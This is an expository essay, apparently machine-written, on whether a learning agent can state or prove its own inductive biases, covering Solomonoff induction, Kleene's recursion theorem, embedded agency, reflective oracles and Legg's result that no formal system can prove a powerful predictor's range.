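# Can a learning agent specify or verify its own inductive biases?

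## What an inductive bias is, and what it would mean to specify or verify one

In machine learning, a learner is a procedure that takes data and returns predictions or hypotheses about cases not yet seen. Examples include spam filters, weather models and the large neural networks behind chatbots. A learner's inductive bias is everything other than the data that determines which prediction or hypothesis it chooses. Every learner has one, because past observations alone never determine what comes next. Researchers usually study this bias from the outside, but if a learner can reason about itself, we can also ask whether it could state its own bias completely, prove claims about it, or find good grounds for relying on it. Answers have come from computability theory, logic and the philosophy of induction, and experiments on language models have recently added evidence. The answers depend heavily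 on what the learner is asked to state or check.

### Why the data cannot choose

The rule "repeat the block 011 forever" fits the four bits 0, 1, 1, 0 and makes the fifth bit 1. The rule "repeat the block 0110 forever" fits them equally well but makes the fifth bit 0. A fifth observation would rule out one of these two, but infinitely many other rules would still fit the data, some making the sixth bit 0 and others making it 1.

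*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021), which discusses theorems that generalise this predicament, treats a learner as a function from data to conclusions. Its example is a person who guesses each morning whether the day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Three days allow 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learner needs one guess for the first morning, two for the second (one for each possible record so far) and four for the third. Each of these seven guesses has two options, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners, including odd ones such as the learner that expects a tasty bowl because the last two were bad. Choosing a learner determines which histories it will predict well. Each learner predicts perfectly in exactly one history and wrongly every time in exactly one other. It makes one error in each of three other histories and two errors in each of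 the remaining three.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning is impossible without a bias. He did not mean the word as a criticism. Gordon and desJardins, in their work on how learning systems select biases, quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. A second version of the oatmeal example shows why learning needs a bias. Suppose bowls differ in three yes-or-no features, which gives eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has tasted six of them. There are four ways to label the other two kinds as tasty or not, and each kind is tasty in exactly two of them. A learner that admits every labelling and favours none therefore faces an exact tie on every new case and can only recall its examples.

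### Three forms a bias can take

The most explicit form of inductive bias is a prior, the probabilities a Bayesian learner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a learner gives "repeat 011" a prior of 3/4 and "repeat 0110" a prior of 1/4. Both hypotheses give the data 0110 probability 1, so their probabilities stay the same, and the learner predicts a 1 for the fifth bit with probability 3/4, a number that comes entirely from the prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, says the prior expresses inductive assumptions that, on the standard Bayesian view, nobody can justify absolutely.

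A learner can also exclude hypotheses altogether. One that considers only repeating blocks of up to three bits has a single candidate left after 0110, the block 011, so it predicts 1 with certainty. Fitting a straight line to a scatter of points likewise excludes every curve before any data arrive. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods leave this choice to the user, who supplies a set of hypotheses along with the data. That set makes only part of the bias explicit. Gordon and desJardins distinguish the bias in which hypotheses a learner can represent from the bias in how it searches among them, and two learners with the same hypotheses may search differently.

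Nobody writes down the bias of a neural network. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts the network's parameters (numerical weights, often billions of them) until its outputs match the examples. Many functions match the same examples, so researchers have to find out which ones the network tends to reach. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this for a deliberately small problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their networks had to learn a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs, and were trained on the correct outputs for 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 outputs. A learner that picked among these functions at random did no better than chance on the other inputs, while the trained networks did far better whenever the target function was simple, meaning its list of outputs compressed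 well.

To measure the prior behind this, the team set the network's parameters at random a hundred million times and counted how often each function appeared. Simple functions appeared far more often than complicated ones. When the team drew the parameters from a wider distribution, which weakens the bias towards simplicity, the trained networks generalised much worse on simple targets. So a network does have something we can reasonably call a prior, but estimating it on a toy problem took outside experimenters and a great deal of sampling.

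Larger networks are harder to characterise, as image recognition shows. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) found that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, relied more on texture than on shape, although many researchers had assumed that such networks recognise objects by their shape. The test used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either cue, ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, while human participants chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Much of the network's bias evidently came from its training images, because the share of shape decisions rose from 22% to 81% when the team trained the same architecture on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the object.

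Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) rejected this description in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that the hybrid pictures spread texture over the background as well as the object, and that a forced choice between two cues may show which cue is more conspicuous rather than which one the network depends on. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and only 28% when they scrambled local shape. The comparison is not quite even, because by their own measures this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture in place, while the scrambling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The two results may also be compatible, since a network could follow texture when the cues conflict and still perform well without it. Either way, specialists with full access to a standard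 network still disagree about a one-word summary of its bias.

A trained network can still learn from new data, either through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small new dataset, or from examples placed in its input. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) define a foundation model, a large network trained for general use, as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a prediction function. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen, and then fine-tuned it on a small set of gravitational forces. A bias towards Newtonian mechanics would have let it fill in the remaining forces. Instead, its predictions implied nonsensical laws of gravity that differed between subsets of the data. So the model's accuracy on its training task was weak evidence of how it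 would extrapolate on a new one.

### Four things an agent might state or check

A very small learner helps to separate the questions one can ask about a bias. It guesses 0 before it sees any data, and after that it predicts that the last bit will repeat.

Its *program description* is its own code and parameters. One line of code is enough here. Other programs would make the same predictions, such as one that starts with the first bit and flips it once for every change in the record. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise distinguish a learning function from the many algorithms that could implement it.

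Its *behaviour description* states what it will predict after any given data, which is 1 if the record ends in 1 and 0 otherwise. This description is obvious from the code, but for most learners it is not. Running a program gives the prediction for one record at a time, whereas a behaviour description covers every possible record, and the number of possible records doubles with each added bit. The people in the dispute about texture already have the complete program description of ResNet-50 and still disagree about its behaviour.

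A *range claim* states which problems the learner will eventually get right. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* defines "eventually" exactly. A predictor p can learn to predict an infinite sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some m such that p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m. The predictor then makes only finitely many errors, though nobody need know when the last one will come. The small learner, which predicts that each bit will equal the one before it, can learn exactly those sequences that become constant at some point. If a sequence is constant from position k onwards, all the learner's predictions from there on are right. Conversely, if all its predictions are right from position m onwards, each bit after m equals the one before, so the sequence is constant from m. On the sequence 101010…, the learner is wrong at every step. Legg shows that every computable predictor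 has a sequence on which it is always wrong, constructed by making each bit the opposite of the predictor's guess.

A *fit claim* is a statement that the bias suits the world the learner is in. Suppose the bits record whether a lamp is on at noon each day. Whether "the last bit repeats" is a good bias depends on the lamp and its owner, so studying the code can't determine this. A bias can also fit a sequence outside the learner's range. If the bits record rain, and nine days in ten match the day before, the learner is right 90% of the time, which may be good enough for its user. But the record never becomes constant, so the learner never learns it in Legg's sense.

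The code determines the behaviour, and the behaviour determines the range, but it may not be possible to work out either from the code. Specifying a bias means giving a program description or a behaviour description. Verifying one means establishing, by proof or by test, that a claim about behaviour, range or fit is true.

### Programs, proofs and a prior over all programs

The standard definition of a program goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes. A program is a finite table of instructions for an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. For each state of the machine and each symbol under its head, the table fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A function is computable if some program computes it, however long that takes. A program halts when it reaches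 a final state, but some programs never do, and no program can correctly decide for every program whether it will halt. Halting matters for learners because a procedure that runs forever on some record makes no prediction there, so Legg counts a program as a predictor only if it returns an answer on every finite string.

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules in which a machine can check proofs. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Soundness is a stronger property, which requires that everything the system proves is true. Suppose the small learner reasons in a system for arithmetic with the extra axiom that the record in front of it will eventually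 become constant. It can then prove that its errors will stop. If the record keeps changing forever, that conclusion is false, even though the system may be consistent. Gödel's theorems add that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, and cannot prove its own consistency.

This literature often returns to a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, in which the hypotheses are all possible programs. In the usual formulation, a program of length L bits gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The probability of a string of data is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with that string, and the learner predicts the next bit by comparing the weight of the programs that continue with 0 and with 1. Sterkenburg shows that this predictor converges to the right answer on every sequence that a program can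 generate, but that no program can compute its predictions, because some programs in the sum run forever without producing further output and no general method can identify them. A working learner therefore cannot have this bias exactly, even though the bias can be defined in a few lines. Approximations exist, but without any guarantee of how close they are at a given moment. Program length also depends on the choice of universal machine (one that can run every other machine's programs), and different choices can give different predictions from the same data.

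The main views on whether a learner can know its own bias are partly about different claims. One view concerns how much of a behaviour description a learner that contains its own code can derive from that program description. Legg's paper belongs to a debate about range claims, in particular whether a powerful learner can prove its own. Logicians have asked whether a reasoner can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, and Löb's theorem is the central result on this question. That is also a kind of range claim, in which the problems are mathematical statements and the learner's answers are proofs. Research on probabilistic self-trust replaces proof with degrees of belief. These include beliefs about what the reasoner will later believe, so this research also covers behaviour descriptions. The philosophy of induction is mostly about fit.

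## The view that a learner can know its bias by containing its own program

The most optimistic view comes from computability theory. A program can hold a complete copy of its own text and compute with it, so a learner can have an exact description of itself. Anything the learner still doesn't know about its bias must then follow from that text.

### A program that prints itself

A complete self-copy can look impossible. If a program prints its own text by quoting it, the quotation has to include the quotation, which has to include itself again, and so on without end. Programmers avoid this regress by using one piece of text twice. Here is an English version:

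Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up writing the instruction itself. In the programming language Python, one line does the same:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part in quotation marks is a template with a gap, marked `%r`. The rest of the line fills the gap with the quoted template and prints the result, which is the whole line. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, compare such programs to the self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann began to think about in the late 1940s. In his design, one component follows a blueprint to build a new machine, and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it, so that the new machine can reproduce too.

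Printing is only one thing a program can do with its own text. The general result is the second recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. Suppose f is any computable procedure that turns each program text into another program text. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does, with the same output on every input. The proof doubles a text in the same way as the printing program:

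1. For any program text x, let d(x) be the program "run x on its own text, then run whatever program comes out". Writing d(x) down is easy, even if running it would take forever.
2. Let v be the program that takes a text x and returns f(d(x)).
3. Let e be d(v). To run e is to run v on its own text, which returns f(d(v)), and then to run that. Since d(v) is e, running e amounts to running f(e).

This lets a designer include the line "let p be my own program text" in any learner. The designer first writes a recipe that takes a program text and a record of data as inputs. The theorem then supplies a version of the learner that follows this recipe with its own text as the first input. For example, the small learner that predicts a repeat of the last bit could also return p whenever someone asks for its program. Its predictions would stay the same, and its description of its program would be exact.

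In the University of Delaware's *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case illustrates the theorem with a robot. The robot has a transparent front and stands before a mirror, so it can see its whole program and copy it onto a board. Because the copy is outside the robot, it doesn't have to include a copy of itself. The robot can then use this self-model in any computation. Case also reports a result by his student James Royer that self-reference and the ordinary "if-then-else" instruction cannot replace each other, but together are enough to build every other control structure in a programming language.

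Case (2011), in *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality*, calls such a self-copy "usable, perfect self-knowledge". He accepts that quantum mechanics forbids a copy perfect down to the quantum state, but a program is a pattern of bits, which computers copy reliably.

The theorem guarantees that a self-describing version of any learner exists, but not that a learner someone has already built can read its own program. Zhang and colleagues make this point about language models, which would need an adequate description of their parameters and of the machinery that runs them to modify themselves completely. They found no evidence that current models have access to such a description, and they call what these models can do "quasi-introspection".

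### Learners that learn themselves

So far the designer has supplied the self-description, but some learners can also arrive at one from data. *Self-learning inductive inference machines* (Cerans and Smith, 1991) shows that some learning algorithms learn programs for their own algorithms, in addition to other functions.

In this branch of learning theory, the data are the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … of a function f on the whole numbers. After each value, the learner guesses a program that computes f. It succeeds if its guesses eventually stop changing and the final guess is right. A simple code assigns a number to every finite record of data and to every program, so the learner is itself a function from numbers to numbers, and its own outputs can serve as data.

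The recursion theorem can turn any learner N that always returns a guess into a learner M that learns everything N learns and also learns itself. M has access to its own program text, e. After each new value, M computes its own first few outputs and compares them with the data so far. It guesses e while they agree, and guesses whatever N would guess once they disagree. (M doesn't loop, because with a suitable coding of the data as numbers, it only needs its outputs on numbers smaller than its current input.) If the data are M's own outputs, M always guesses e, which is correct. If the data come from any other function, a disagreement eventually appears and M follows N from then on.

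This result is encouraging because M gains self-knowledge and can still learn everything it could before. But M recognises itself only because it already had e. Although it ends up with the right program, it can't determine at any stage whether the data come from itself or from another function that has agreed with it so far. Case says much the same of science, where researchers don't know when, if ever, their explanations have become good ones.

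In a second use of self-reference in learning theory, the data describe themselves. Case discusses functions that take only finitely many values, the largest of which is the code number of a program for the function. A learner can succeed on all of them by always guessing the program whose code number is the largest value it has seen. But no learner can succeed on all of them if it must never propose a program whose predictions contradict data it has already seen. This rule sounds like common sense, so a learner that inspected its own code might well adopt it, and would then be unable to learn some of these functions. Perfect access to its own program is therefore not enough for a learner to know which changes would be improvements.

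In *Measuring Learning Complexity with Criteria Epitomizers*, Case and Kötzing (2011) call problems of this second type "self-learning." Their learner runs each new piece of data as a program and adopts the output as its guess. Such problems are very useful for showing that one definition of successful learning is more demanding than another, but the learner needs no knowledge of itself to solve them. They may look contrived, but Case expects natural examples to turn up, as they did after Kurt Gödel used a self-referential sentence to show that arithmetic has unprovable truths.

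### Whether an agent fits inside its own head

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant object to complete self-models because an agent "can't fit inside its own head." An agent is part of its environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent. That self-model would be as big as the agent.

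The self-printing program shows that an agent can contain a description of its own program. The description takes up space, and Zhang and colleagues note that each new function has to go into both the working part of the program and the description, which doubles the space it needs. But the description can be compressed, and it needn't contain a further description of itself.

The objection is much stronger for the agent's momentary state. A memory of 1,000 bits can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so an exact record of an arbitrary state takes all 1,000 bits. A program text avoids this problem because it gives only the rules by which memory changes and leaves out the contents.

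A further difficulty is that a learner containing its complete program still cannot simulate its whole response to an input before responding. Suppose a program first simulates its own complete response to the input it was given, then does at least one more step. If the whole run takes n steps, the simulation alone must take at least n, so n would have to be at least n + 1. No finite number satisfies this, so the program never finishes. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the self-simulation to some number of steps T. If simulating one step takes ten steps of work, a program that runs for a million steps can simulate at most 100,000 steps of its own run.

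### Why the text does not give the behaviour in time

A learner that contains its own program can run its prediction rule on any single record, but it can't get a full description of its behaviour by checking records one at a time. There are about 10³⁰ records of 100 bits, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Shortcuts exist for many learners, including the one that repeats the last bit, but no shortcut works for all learners.

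To see why, take any program P and build a learner from it. Given a record of n bits, the learner runs P for n steps, then predicts 1 if P has halted and 0 otherwise. This learner always gives an answer, and its text is only slightly longer than P's. But it will predict 1 at some point if and only if P halts, and no general method can determine whether a program halts. For instance, P might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers. Even with a perfect copy of its own code, the learner would then have to settle the conjecture to find out whether it will ever predict 1.

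Zhang and colleagues find a similar limit for programs that rewrite themselves, because no general procedure can decide whether a change to the program is an improvement.

### An agent that defies its own forecast

A forecast can also fail because the agent reacts to it. Suppose an agent has to press a left or a right button, and it has a forecasting program F that takes the text of any agent and always returns "left" or "right". By the recursion theorem, the agent can have its own text e. It runs F on e and presses the button F didn't return, so F is wrong about this agent. The argument works for any F that always gives an answer, and it uses the same kind of reversal as Legg's sequence that defeats a predictor.

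Having F run the agent and watch what it does would not repair F. The agent starts by running F, which would run the agent, which would run F again, so the agent would never press either button. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) give this circularity as the reason programs can't in general predict each other by simulation.

The agent's choice is still determined. An engineer who runs F on e and sees "left" knows that the agent will press right, and her forecast is correct as long as the agent doesn't see it and react. So an outsider can work out an agent's behaviour from its text, even though the agent can't get a correct forecast before it acts. MIRI's example is a map of a road that hasn't been built yet, whose builders will see the map and choose a route to prove it wrong. Every possible route has a correct map, but the mapmaker can't produce it for these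 builders.

Most agents don't want to defy forecasts about themselves, but competition can give them a reason to. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the opponent's move has every reason to beat it, so the opponent has every reason to change a move that becomes predictable. If an agent instead always follows its forecast, F will be right whatever it returns, so we can't use its accuracy to judge how well it models the agent.

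Accurate self-knowledge can also get in the way of choosing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that may take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the five, it assigns probability zero to taking the ten. The expected value of taking the ten is an average over cases with a total probability of zero, so calculating it requires dividing zero by zero.

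A version that relies on proofs does even worse. It can read its own code and searches for a proof that one bill is worth more than the other. Given enough time, it proves that taking the ten would yield nothing, so it takes the five. The conditional it proved is true only because the agent never takes the ten, since a conditional with a false premise is always true.

### Why standard Bayesian agents leave themselves out

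The usual theory of ideal agents avoids these problems by keeping the agent out of the world it reasons about. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers all computable environments, gives more weight to those with shorter programs (as in Solomonoff's prior), and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI's choices, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

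A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives some positive probability to what is really happening. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to guarantee this when the world contains other learners, and the difficulty appears even in a game with two coins. In each round, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks there is a 50% chance that the other always shows heads and a 50% chance that the other always shows tails, and chooses heads when indifferent.

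In round one, both players show heads. Each is now certain that the other always shows heads. In round two, the first player shows heads again to match, and the second shows tails to differ. The first player has now seen heads followed by tails, a sequence to which its prior gave probability zero. Because each player learns, its strategy is not among the other's hypotheses.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a player with a longer list of hypotheses may play differently, and the list may not include that new strategy. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a set of hypotheses that is rich enough to be interesting and also contains the best strategies of the agents that use it. Wyeth and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that earlier work produced many impossibility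 results.

According to MIRI, a Bayesian predictor without a grain of truth still never does much worse than its best hypothesis, though the possible shortfall is larger the less prior probability that hypothesis received. But the predictor's beliefs may oscillate forever, and events it gives a 70% probability needn't happen 70% of the time. The missing grain of truth is a direct problem for a learner trying to determine its own bias, because a hypothesis space that excludes the learner can't represent the truth about how the learner will behave.

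### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way for machines to predict machines of their own type. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Oracles normally lead to a hierarchy in which machines with one oracle can predict ordinary programs, machines with a stronger oracle can predict those machines, and none can predict machines of its own type. A *reflective oracle* instead answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle.

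Each question to the oracle is whether a given machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which removes the paradox.

The defiant agent shows how. It outputs 1 for the right button and 0 for the left. It asks the oracle whether its probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes, and the agent would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer no, and the agent would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer yes half the time. Fallenstein and his co-authors prove that an oracle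 exists that handles all such questions at once.

The agent now has a correct belief about its own behaviour, but here the belief is no more informative than a coin toss. The original agent was deterministic and would have pressed one particular button. With the oracle, the agent chooses at random, and this randomness allows the forecast to be accurate.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used this construction for learning agents. The agents' hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. The paper proves that, for a broad class of priors over these environments, a machine with the same oracle can compute an agent's best strategy. An environment that contains another such agent is therefore among the hypotheses, so each agent assigns the other a positive probability. In the coin game, for example,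 the players can each show heads half the time and be right about each other.

This solves the problem for agents that reason about their equals. Wyeth and colleagues extended the construction to agents with more than two actions and used it to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory centred on self-prediction. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including both the agent's way of acting and its surroundings. The agent predicts its next action as well as its next observation, and it updates on its own actions as it does on any other evidence. Its prior covers all computable universes and favours simple ones, and reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. The agent's predictions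 then converge to the true probabilities, including those of its own actions.

This self-knowledge is less direct than having a copy of one's own program. The agent is uncertain about itself and learns by watching what it does. It can also learn about itself from others. Two similar agents take less code to describe than two unrelated ones, so a prior that favours simplicity makes some resemblance between agents more likely. What a similar agent does is then evidence about what this agent will do, and vice versa.

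Meulemans and colleagues apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Each copy gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because neither copy's choice affects the other's. Both sides can accept that the copies will choose alike, but they disagree about what the agent should do with this self-knowledge.

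A prior this broad also helps with the ten-dollar bill. For each action, the prior includes some computable universe in which the agent takes it, so no action has a probability of exactly zero, which avoids the division by zero. But if the agent almost never takes an action, its estimate of what would follow depends on universes it considers very unlikely, and it has little experience to correct that estimate.

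The framework has two main limits as an account of how a learner could know its bias. The first is that convergence concerns only the history that actually unfolds. The agent learns to predict its own actions well in the situations it meets, but a behaviour description also covers how it would respond to records it will never see. Two universes may agree on everything the agent has done so far but differ on how it would have responded to other data, and further observation may never distinguish them.

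The second is the computing power these agents require. MIRI notes that an agent with a reflective oracle needs unlimited processing power and already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues show that the requirements are milder than they might be, because a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though it can't signal when they have settled. Logical induction, a method for holding reasonable beliefs about mathematical statements before one can prove them, does not assume that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. It addresses the situation of a real learner with a copy of its own program. The program fixes the learner's behaviour, but the learner must act before it has worked out most of what the program implies.

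## The view that no powerful learner can prove what it is able to learn

A claim about a learner's range is much weaker than a description of its behaviour, and proving the range of the learner that repeats the last bit took only a few lines. In 2006 Legg argued that very powerful learners, those with very wide ranges, exist, but that once the range is wide enough, nobody can prove that any particular learner has it.

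### A sequence that defeats each predictor

The argument starts from a sequence on which a predictor p is always wrong. We can build one for any p by running p on the bits written so far, writing the opposite of its guess, and repeating. For the last-bit learner, this produces 101010…

This recipe is short, and the rest of the argument depends on that. Legg defines the complexity of a sequence as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, and the complexity of a predictor as the length of the shortest program that computes its predictions. A program for the always-wrong sequence needs only the predictor's program and a few instructions for flipping bits, so if the predictor has complexity K(p), the sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c, where c is the same for every predictor.

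The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's account, Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can meet both requirements. Here the predictions are probabilities, so each bit of the sequence that defeats the method is one to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the method, so the sequence is computable, but the method never gives the next bit a high probability.

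Solomonoff's predictor detects every computable pattern, but it is uncomputable. Approximating it doesn't avoid Putnam's argument. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who uses an approximation has to decide when to stop refining it and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so it fails to detect the pattern in some computable sequence.

### Why a wide range needs a long program

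A short predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, its shortest program must be roughly a million bits long, yet the last-bit learner makes no errors after the first of those zeros. But a short predictor can't learn *every* sequence up to a high complexity.

A predictor has range n if it can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. Suppose p has range n. It never learns the sequence on which all its predictions are wrong, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. The sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for p and c is a constant. Hence K(p) > n − c, and a predictor with range one million needs a program at least about a million bits long.

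Legg shows that a program slightly longer than n bits is enough. His predictor contains h, the exact number of programs of up to n bits that keep writing output forever. To predict the next bit after a record of k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have written at least k + 1 bits. It then copies the next bit from the first of these that agrees with the record. Programs that eventually stop writing can cause errors at first, but there are only finitely many of them, so once the record is long enough, the h programs that reach k + 1 bits are exactly the ones that write forever. If one of those generates the data, the predictor eventually stops making errors.

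Suppose there were only four programs. A writes 0000…, B writes 0101…, C writes 010 and then runs forever without writing more, and D writes 0111…. Here h is 3. After the record 010, the predictor waits until three programs have written four bits. These must be A, B and D, and only B matches the record, so the prediction is B's fourth bit, 1. With h = 4, the predictor would wait forever for C. With h = 2, it might stop after A and D had written four bits and miss B, if B was slower.

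The number h is smaller than 2ⁿ⁺¹, so it takes at most n + 1 bits to write down. For n = 1,000 it has at most 302 decimal digits, and in a concise programming language the whole predictor might fit on a page or two.

If a predictor's program is too short, no amount of data lets it learn certain sequences. For every n, Legg constructs a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits ever learns, although a program only a little longer than n bits generates it. The sequence is chosen to make one particular predictor wrong at every step, the one that always copies whichever of the shorter predictors has made the fewest errors so far. The current leader is therefore always wrong, so the error count of every short predictor grows without limit. To learn this sequence, a learner needs the missing information in its bias from the start.

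### The search that rules out a proof

Let F be a formal system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can in principle carry out almost all of their proofs. Legg proves that F has a threshold m such that, for every n above m, F contains no proof that any particular predictor has range n.

A search program S can go through all possible proofs in F, shortest first, and check each one. If it finds a proof of a statement of the form "p has range n", where p is an explicit program, it outputs p and stops. The text of S has to include the axioms and rules of F, whose length doesn't depend on n, and the number n itself. Writing n takes few bits, about 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million.

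Suppose S finds a predictor p for n = 1,000,000. Then p can be described as "whatever S outputs", which takes only about 20 bits more than a fixed text. But a predictor with range one million must have a complexity of about a million bits. If the fixed text is much shorter than that, this is a contradiction, so S never finds a predictor and the proof doesn't exist.

Ordinary mathematics proves that predictors with range n exist for every n, because the construction with h works for every n. But above the threshold, it cannot prove that any particular program has range n. The predictor with the correct h has fully explicit code, and it does have range n. If F could prove that h was correct, it could combine that proof with the reasoning about the construction to prove that the predictor has range n. So F cannot prove that h is correct. Anyone could list the 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidate values of h and write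 a program for each. One of those programs would have range n, but F cannot prove which one.

It is hard to verify h program by program because someone would have to settle whether each short program writes forever, and short programs can encode hard mathematics. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a 25-state Turing machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. If we change the machine so that it writes a 0 at every step, it writes forever exactly when the conjecture is true. Another machine, with 748 states, halts if and only if ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove that this machine runs forever unless ZF is inconsistent.

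### How high the threshold is

Legg estimates that m would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, but he gives no calculation. The figure has to cover the search program S, so 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, would have to hold the axioms of set theory, a proof checker and the search instructions.

Most other estimates concern a closely related theorem by Gregory Chaitin, on which Legg modelled his proof. Chaitin showed that each formal system has a threshold above which it cannot prove the complexity of any particular string to lie. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) puts this threshold at roughly the complexity of the system, and suggests 5,000 as a possible value for ZFC. According to *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), the threshold doesn't exceed 100,000 for most natural choices. *The Busy Beaver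 Competition* (2009) gives a textbook bound, measured in Turing machine states, that is a tower of ten 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

The 748-state machine offers a rough check on Legg's estimate of 1,000 bits, since it also has to contain the axioms and a way of working through proofs. Written as a plain table, it takes about 17,000 bits. A 432-state version, which was still awaiting verification in 2025, would take about 9,300. These figures suggest that Legg's estimate is on the low side, but they don't refute it, because a more economical programming language could well need fewer bits.

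The number also depends on an arbitrary choice of machine to define program length. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's objection that Chaitin's threshold varies strongly with this choice. Someone could design a machine on which a single short instruction starts a search through the proofs of set theory, or one on which every program is wastefully long. Legg's threshold varies in the same way, so we can't infer much from it about how powerful, in absolute terms, a learner has to be before it becomes impossible to prove what it can learn. Some threshold exists whichever machine is used.

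### Whether consistency is enough

Legg states his theorem for any consistent system F that can express range claims. But in the proof he also assumes that if F proves "p has range n", then p has that range. A consistent system can prove falsehoods, so this assumption is stronger than consistency and amounts to soundness for range claims.

*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states Chaitin's theorem for any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic. Consistency is enough because a false claim that a string has high complexity can always be refuted in finitely many steps, by running a short program that prints the string. A false range claim has no such refutation in general, since a predictor that has made a thousand errors on a sequence could still stop making errors after the next one.

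A slightly longer argument repairs Legg's proof for systems that contain ordinary arithmetic. Suppose S halts with output p. F can verify this, because the run of S is a finite computation. F can also prove that a predictor with range n needs a program of about n bits, since the argument is elementary. So F proves that p has range n and can also prove that p is too simple to have range n. A consistent system cannot do both, so a consistent F contains no proof that p has range n. For very weak systems, or systems with odd axioms that can state range claims but not reason about them properly, the proof would still need to assume soundness.

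### What remains provable

The theorem rules out only unconditional proofs. F can prove the conditional claim "if h is the number of programs of up to n bits that write forever, then this predictor has range n". Adding the true value of h to F as a new axiom gives a system that proves the range claim unconditionally. This is compatible with the theorem because the new axiom is about n bits long, which makes the system more complex and raises its threshold.

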